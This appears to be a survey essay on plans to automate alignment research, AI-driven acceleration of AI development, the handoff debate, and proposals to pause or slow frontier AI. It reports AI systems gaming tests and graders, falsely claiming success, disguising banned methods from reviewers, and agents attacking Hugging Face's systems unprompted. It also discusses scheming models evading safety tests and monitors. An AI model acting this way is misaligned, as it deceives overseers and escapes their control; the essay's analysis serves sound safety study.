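This is better evidence about incentives than about whether the plan works, because nobody got as far as carrying it out. The plan needs a lot of computing power just when that power is most valuable for making stronger models. OpenAI's current target is also broader. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system could work on capabilities as easily as on safety.

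### Checking and inventing

Leike was optimistic mainly because he thought evaluating alignment research should be easier than producing it. A mathematician can follow a proof in a day even if it took years to find. If alignment research is similar, people can use AI systems far cleverer than themselves to do it, as long as they can recognise good work.

AI labour is also cheap and plentiful. In a 2026 experiment described below, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained models on, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. One person's pay would cover about 37 agents. Checking the agents' work reduces this advantage. If each hour of an agent's work needs six minutes of a person's time, the full cost is $19 an hour, about an eighth of a human researcher's pay.

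In the 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith called automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. His next essay in the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is mostly about how to check a piece of work or the system that produced it. Carlsmith thinks some kinds of work are much easier to check than others, and he is most hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or prove formally. AI agents could do an enormous amount of this research, and some of it would show which ways of supervising AI catch errors. People could then use those methods to automate conceptual research, such as working out whether good behaviour in tests will last once a system is able to seize power. Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot", but that there are many ways to fail.

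Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that if an AI output were powerful enough to save the world, people could not check it before relying on it. Carlsmith's answer is, in effect, to have people check many smaller results instead of asking for such an output, using each result to check the next. This works only if the later results actually depend on the earlier ones.

Accurate checking also matters more when there is more research to check. Suppose agents submit 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and 5% of the others. They accept 100 sound proposals and 495 unsound ones, so only 17% of what they accept is sound. Running more agents doesn't change that percentage, but reducing the share of unsound proposals that reviewers accept from 5% to 0.1% raises it to 91%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't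 solved*, that the basic methods of using AI to help people check AI had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

### Errors without bad intentions

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail disastrously even if no agent ever tries to sabotage it. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up, but alignment researchers can't test a possibly dangerous AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Experts disagree about such judgements, and may all be wrong in the same way.

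Other sciences have recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise, and their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, a company may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

People make such errors too, so the objection must be that errors in AI systems' research will be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think so. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

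Current AI systems already produce misleading work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers can easily catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible. Christiano worries about what happens when developers try to train such behaviour away. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a transcript of his Hinton Lectures with an introduction, describes models that respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

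A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every result in it is right. Suppose five tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, a scheming model passes all five about once in 3,000 tries. If half of the misses come from models that can always tell when they are being tested, a scheming model passes all five about 10% of the time. AI systems that do safety research make this problem worse because they tend to make the same mistakes as each other, like the copies in Christiano's scheme.

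The strength of this critique depends on how much of alignment research lacks a clear test. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, doubts the plan for a different reason, one that would apply even if the automated researcher were brilliant and honest. *Six thoughts on AI safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that an AI scientist alone won't solve the problem, because safety takes work at every stage of building and running a system.

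### Ten generations

Even a small chance of failure in each generation of AI systems adds up. If each of ten generations has an independent 95% chance of keeping the intended aims, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance per generation is 99%, the result is about 90%, and if it is 90%, about 35%.

The generations would not really be independent, which could raise or lower the total chance of success. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the alignment method, which every generation shares, doesn't work at all. It then fails either the first time or never, and the chance that all ten generations keep their aims is 95%. The risk may also fall over time if each good generation leaves better tools for the next. If it starts at 5% and halves every time, the total chance of success is about 90%. But later systems will probably be harder to understand than earlier ones.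 If the risk starts at 5% and grows by a quarter every time, the chance that all ten succeed is only 15%.

The calculation also assumes that no generation after a bad one can be sound, which might be wrong. If each generation's soundness were independent of the others', the tenth would have a 95% chance of being sound whatever had happened to the first nine. But a misaligned agent that helps to train its successor can pass on its aims, or hide the successor's faults from the developers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, call this a misalignment cycle. If misalignment always passes on, the tenth generation is sound only when all ten are, so the chance is again 60%. If people and their tools have an even chance of correcting the problem in each generation that follows a bad one, it is about 91%.

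Recovery therefore matters at least as much as the original 5%. Recovery is most likely in early generations, when people can still follow the research and a misaligned agent is too weak to do much about being found out.

### AI systems that did alignment research

Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of the plan. In one, by Wen and colleagues, AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem that the Superalignment team had studied. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which reused Wen and colleagues' set-up to study persuasion, describes agents that post findings to a shared forum and score their methods automatically. An agent can sway the others by choosing which results to report, without addressing them directly. Errors could spread through such a forum in much the same way.

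Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing the results. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate monitor read their code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

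For each of the ten faults, the agents found a method that also improved the score on a benchmark they hadn't been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven faults for which people had proposed something, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average.

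The comparison favors the agents, because the people had one attempt each and no chance to test and revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so experienced researchers apparently had little to add once somebody had decided what to measure.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the actual plan, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, aligned an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging for small steps in capability like this one, where a standard index puts the two models at 156 and 158. The audit covered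 only the same ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, although they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents also tended to propose similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which gives some support to the worry about correlated errors.

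Agents did much worse without a score to aim at. In Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team mainly from Princeton gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they mostly added caveats and carried on. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that the papers came from AI. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also found limits, reporting that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas for new benchmarks and that current agents are poor at locating where a piece of research relies on gaming the score.

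So agents are already good at reducing a fault that somebody has learned to measure, but much worse at deciding what is worth measuring. Carlsmith and Bowkis both distinguish roughly these two kinds of research. Carlsmith proposes using the first kind to make the second checkable, but none of these experiments has tested that.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The systems that would do the safety research also make AI more capable. By late 2026 there were some measurements of how fast they were doing so.

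OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 25% of those to write the code that serves finished models to users. Infobae noted that part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds that work that looks finished can still need a lot of correction.

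People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage for long.

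METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying the overall effect. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and according to Infobae it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Much of the evidence is secret because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

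Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, but they could be consistent with its own figure. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

No comparable figure exists for safety research, although the plan depends on how the two compare. Suppose that without AI's help, building a dangerous system would take six years and learning to make it safe would take five. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safety work finishes first, after two and a half years against three. If it doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, the dangerous system arrives four months before the safety work is done. OpenAI reports that the working time its staff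 spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any of its main research areas. This measures effort, and the company doesn't say how much closer it came to a solution.

In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader gave a reason to expect automation to help safety research less than capability research. Capability research ultimately has objective measures, such as revenue, and a company can recover from a failed attempt, whereas alignment research has to rely on human judgement and may not get a second try. The reader thought this difference might be inherent to the two fields, so that no amount of work on automating alignment would remove it. Chen and colleagues partly agree. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, and the researchers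 expect progress to slow when a fault shows up only after an agent has worked for days. A company could partly compensate by giving safety research a larger share of its agents or by slowing capability research.

### The dispute over handoff

The plan's last step, in which people hand over the main responsibility to AI systems, became a public controversy in late 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned in a report by Pistillo and colleagues that the handoff was already well under way. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and count it as complete when no person is involved in any of the three.

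By their account, the first part is nearly finished. Claude writes over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. On the company's own scale, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI is also taking over review. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, people read about one in a million of all records, though they still decide what to release.

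Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies through the remaining steps, for the reason Gwern gave about tools and agents. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person, so removing the wait could make the sessions up to five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a standard for reporting how far each company has gone, especially in review and decisions, but they do not propose a ban.

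Few people openly defend a complete handoff. In a post, Mowshowitz collected positions on "handoverism", the idea that AI should take charge. The policy analyst Dean Ball had called it the silent consensus in the field, but Mowshowitz reports that Leike denied this and disavowed the idea. Leike's disavowal is compatible with his work since 2022, because someone can want AI to do most of the alignment research without wanting it to govern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the same distinction after Axios reported that some people at the company favoured surrendering decisions to AI. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He also wrote that using AI for alignment research is incredibly valuable but needs caution, because people may not be able to trust the work. He added that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models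 without meaningful human supervision.

Barak also wants people to stay in control. In March he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Later that year, as Mowshowitz summarises it, he proposed that people use aligned AIs to keep ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks this plan will fail on the current path, and that success would require a limit on the pace of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce.

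Mowshowitz praised the post and drew a harsher conclusion from it. He thinks the companies know that a handoff is a bad outcome, have nothing better, and hope that they and their AIs will work something out along the way. He thinks every alternative he has seen that still includes superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

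He and Barak agree about the present course but disagree about whether people can stay in charge of AI systems much more capable than themselves with help from other such systems. This is the same disagreement as in the checking argument, on a larger scale. People can delegate nearly all the work and keep the decisions if they can reliably tell good AI advice from bad. Otherwise, the AI systems will largely determine the decisions, whoever formally makes them.

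People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported that in September a group including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, writing in a personal capacity, warned that people who leave the research process may lose the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns of complacency, because a handover to AI systems of nearly human ability might go well at first but leave little margin for error later. By then an agent might recommend dropping a line of safety research for reasons that only other agents can follow, and the person approving the decision would have no good way to refuse.

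## Stopping until safety is understood

Handing safety research to AI systems makes sense only if people can tell good research from bad by the time they depend on it. MIRI doubts they can, and since 2024 it has asked governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. This is a large change for MIRI. Its founders set out in 2000 to build an advanced AI themselves, and one of them, Yudkowsky, thought in 2001 that a ban was nearly impossible.

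### How MIRI came to want a halt

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and should at least try to fail with dignity. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In Time that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

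Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, much as they threaten force over nuclear weapons, and had never suggested that private individuals attack anything. They also accepted that states might have to enforce such a treaty against a country with nuclear weapons.

MIRI adopted the same aim in 2024, when it gave up hope that technical research would solve alignment in time. It now wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. Its staff chose to say so bluntly because they thought politicians who heard only mild worries would offer weak rules instead of agreeing to a shutdown.

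Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well, without designing its goals, and that good performance doesn't show what it will want once it has more options. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained to please people might end up wanting something that coincided with pleasing them only during training. If it were superintelligent, it could pursue that at everyone's expense.

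The sweetener example shows that such a mismatch is possible, but the book's title is true only if a mismatch is nearly certain and always fatal. Readers who find that too strong can still accept a weaker version, since a country that sees even a one-in-four chance of everyone dying has good reason to want its rivals to stop too. The political argument depends on nobody being able to control a superintelligence, because then whoever builds it first gains nothing and a halt is in every country's own interest.

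A ban also looks easier to enforce than it did in 2001, because training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make.

### What the time is for

Few people who want a halt want it to last forever. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes the idea as first getting countries to stop the race, then putting humanity on a better path, and then building aligned superintelligence safely. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the better path includes enhancing human intelligence so that more capable researchers can work on the problem. Enhanced children would need about two decades to grow up, so a halt for this purpose would have to last much longer than the pauses AI companies have discussed.

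Wei Dai wants a long halt for additional reasons. *Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that some dangers would remain even if no AI ever tried to take over, and that at least one of them probably can't be made acceptable without a pause of several decades. More months of testing would do little to reduce these dangers. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, which philosophers have long tried to do. Advanced AI may also favour concentrated power by its nature, and protecting people from expert manipulation may require knowing how to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones.

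In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement to show what a halt might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 took. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspectors. People could keep using existing models.

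The draft also restricts research, and this is its most intrusive part. A limit on computing power becomes weaker whenever someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with less of it. If researchers halved the computing needed every year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken 32 times the limit at the start. MIRI's team therefore wants to prohibit work that would make training more efficient or make cheating harder to detect. Checking that a few hundred mathematicians aren't doing banned research is much harder than counting chips. The team thought its plan could work if governments adopted it straight away, but admitted that the political will didn't exist.

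### The pause debate of 2023

Long before MIRI's draft, people who agreed that AI might destroy the world had argued over whether a pause would help. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the question in 2023, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the open letter's six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. People had signed it to support various stronger proposals.

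The main argument for a pause was that it would give safety researchers more time. But most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause might change nothing. It could also do harm.

The first objection to a pause was that hardware would keep improving. Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. After a three-year pause, its next model could use eight times as much as the last, and researchers would never see the models in between. People call this a compute overhang. It matters most to those who, like Christiano, hope to learn from each system before building a slightly stronger one.

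The other objection was that a pause would mostly bind the people who least needed it. Companies that care about safety are more likely to obey, and a country that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up. A one-year pause by a developer with a one-year lead uses up the whole lead. If the next developer is less careful, the safety research done during the pause may never be used in the system that matters.

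Three proposals tried to meet these objections:

- A surgical pause would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when there are better models to study, and end just before a less careful rival catches up. A leading company could do this alone. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is.
- A regulatory pause would last until a government agency was ready to approve new models, as regulators approve medicines. Alexander noted that regulators are often good at preventing things, including good things. The obvious weakness is an AI that can fool the agency's tests.
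- A total stop avoids relying on those tests, but it has to hold against countries that refuse to join, and for much longer.

Some participants opposed any pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that safety research improves through constant experiments on the best available models, and that a pause would harm it.

Amodei made a version of this argument three years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive or act in the world coherently. He compared studying them for dangerous behaviour to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026. That supports the surgical pause, although better models also leave less room for a mistake about the timing. His argument doesn't address Yudkowsky's and Dai's reasons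 for wanting time, because raising a generation of abler people and making progress in philosophy don't require a stronger AI to study.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. In the story, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while every other country acts in its own interests. Alexander, who wrote some of it, described it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

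The core is a joint regime between the United States and China, which would work even if each side expected the other to cheat:

1. The two governments take control of new chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the two countries or in places where the two have great influence. The governments tell them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
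2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is running. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

This deal answers the 2023 objections better than a voluntary pause does. The careful side doesn't lose its lead to a rival that continues, because both sides slow down together and each can see that the other is doing so. Hardware can still improve, but neither side can use its accumulated chips for one sudden jump without the other noticing. Plan A argues that China would agree because it has similar fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, the deal is less attractive to an American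 government that thinks it is winning.

The project also does not expect the regime to last indefinitely, so it proposes that AI development continue at a moderate speed and reach its goals within a decade or two. One reason is that treaties collapse. The last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lost force in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that improving technology might let people train a dangerous AI on the computers of an ordinary university department. Yudkowsky raised the same worry in 2001, but expected it to happen sooner.

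Hidden chips also limit how long Plan A can last. A country that concealed 1.5% of its computing power could train a military AI in secret, though the project calculates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Work that takes a country's whole stock of chips two months would take 1.5% of them about 11 years. But the real time depends on how quickly the hidden researchers learn to use their chips more efficiently. If they doubled the work they got from each chip every year, the hidden 1.5% could do as much after about six years as the whole stock had done at the start. If each doubling took two years, reaching that point would take about twelve years. So Plan A, too, needs either some limit on research or an early end.

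There may also be too little time to begin it. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, took an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. On that timetable, monitoring equipment that takes one or two years to prepare might arrive too late. The governments would have to start with a cruder method, such as switching data centres off and letting inspectors confirm that they are using no power.

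### What waiting costs people now alive

Plan A treats going too slowly as a danger mainly because the agreement might fail. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points instead to the people who die during the wait. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The model counts only people who are already alive and asks which launch date gives them the most expected years of life. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom supposes that it cures ageing, and that people then die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now. They would live about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of disaster *p*, launching today is better than never launching if

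(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, because they can also wait while safety improves. In a simplified version of his model, one person in 40 dies each year before launch, and the risk of disaster starts at 50%. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. If research reduces it by only a hundredth each year, they should launch straight away, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. But somebody who puts the starting risk at 95% should wait about 31 years even at the slower rate, which is long enough for a generation of enhanced researchers to start work. Under the model, they should then launch at a risk of 69%, which few people who want a halt would accept.

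Bostrom's full model also adjusts for quality of life, for people who value near years more than distant ones, and for different rates of progress at different stages. For many settings, it favours moving quickly to a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before using it fully. This is because safety research probably goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, which is close to Amodei's reasoning. The plan requires a developer to stop when using the system would be most profitable.

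The most important objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, if they are counted, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He presents the 2026 result as the consequence of one moral viewpoint and doesn't claim that it settles the matter. Many people alive today also care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival, and would give up some of their own expected years of life for them.

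The 1,400-year figure matters nearly as much. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk in the same comparison would fall from 97% to 33%. Less powerful AI might also cure many diseases during a halt on superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die waiting. And unlike a surgeon, who needs the patient's consent, the people who take the gamble would take it for everyone, including those who would prefer an ordinary lifespan to a small chance of a very long one.

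### Coxon and Amodei

In September 2026, the question of stopping, which had been discussed on forums, became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years on pretraining research, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the announcement drew more than 125 million views. Coxon gave up money by resigning, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and did not yet own any of its stock.

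Coxon's complaint was mainly about competition. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but thought that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to skip steps in its oversight. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He asked for coordination between companies, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

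In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to InfoCom, Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10% and didn't think the company was on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence. A senior employee who agrees with such a warning and stays has less reason to exaggerate than one who is resigning.

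Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* days later and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had started to speed up its own development sharply that summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The agents did this without being asked, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

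He proposed slowing frontier AI development without halting it. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought one or two extra years, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it wouldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

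The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but the American and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader called the proposal a Cold War playbook. China's objection is understandable because Amodei was asking China to slow down with the United States while also asking the United States to keep China behind. Plan A instead offers China a tie, which makes it harder to sell in Washington.

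*Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes Trump's premise. They argue that racing isn't in a country's own interest and that its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and overlook the alternatives. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier argument by Alexander that safety rules add only 1–2% to the cost of training, while the United States has about ten times China's computing power. With that lead, such rules wouldn't decide the race, though a halt of several years might.

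Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objected to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader. The limits may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have governments set them.

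Amodei went further in November, though not as far as Coxon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By then the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and endorsed evaluators inside companies.

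### Alexander's case against stopping alone

That autumn, Alexander thought many people worried about AI had begun to demand more than an agreement. He named their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it in a post called *Against SURA*. He defined it as the view that a company that understands the danger must stop building advanced AI even if it expects its rivals to continue. On this view, the company's employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that understands the danger should restrict AI even if other countries won't.

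Alexander still wanted a global pause, which he called Plan A after the AI Futures Project's proposal. He objected to having no plan for what happens if the race goes on, and he wanted to preserve a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a critical reply, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
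2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the leading careful companies agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

This is the surgical pause of 2023, preceded by a race. Alexander reasoned that if careful people leave the leading companies, those companies will be less careful when step 2 arrives, or somebody worse will be in the lead. He thought a global pause probably wouldn't happen, so he expected many of the good futures to come through Plan C. Sacrificing Plan C to make Plan A slightly more likely could therefore lower the overall chance of survival.

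Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C by citing Alexander's earlier recommendation of "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest debate that work better for people who are right. Buterin argued that Plan C works equally well for anybody who believes they are the good side. An American nationalist who wants the United States to dominate and a safety researcher who wants to protect the world would both race, for much the same reason. If every developer thinks this way, they create the race that Plan C was meant to help them survive. Alexander answered that he had always put bargaining first, a reply that *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes and disputes. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

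Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead but wouldn't leave the field to careless rivals. Alexander thought it was easier to get companies to promise to stop if the others did. Irving doubted this because each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that stops first at least gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

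Protesters had already demanded this conditional promise in March 2026, when a group called StopTheRace.ai marched on AI company offices to ask each company to agree to stop if all the others did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted the principle, and Anthropic had shown interest without committing. Six months later, the companies' leaders were publicly supporting a slowdown, but each still had a reason to wait for the others.

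### Where Alexander and Mowshowitz differ

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply to *Against SURA*. He agreed that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He also agreed that if every careful person and company stopped, Plan C would have no chance. He accepted that it makes sense for the world as a whole to pursue the pause while preparing for failure, but he didn't think each person has to do both.

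He also regarded building something that might kill everyone as wrong in itself, whatever competitors do. No measurement will settle that part of the dispute, but much of the rest is about facts:

| Question | Alexander | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is Plan C to end well? | 90% or more if the companies carry it out very well | Very uncertain, and a chance below 10% is a reasonable view |
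| Do protest resignations make a global pause more likely? | No, on balance they harm it | Yes, for each further resignation |
| Do they harm Plan C? | Yes | Reasonable ones probably help it |
| Do models pick up good values by imitating people? | To a large extent, until later training corrupts them | This is highly misleading at best |
| Do most people in AI safety circles now favour SURA? | Yes | No, even a weak version is a minority view |

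Alexander reached his 90% by roughly halving his overall 25% estimate of the risk of doom, since a very good Plan C is better than what he expects to happen. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve alignment alone. Mowshowitz added that the companies might carry out even a workable plan badly, and that their plans for aligned AI could also be disastrous.

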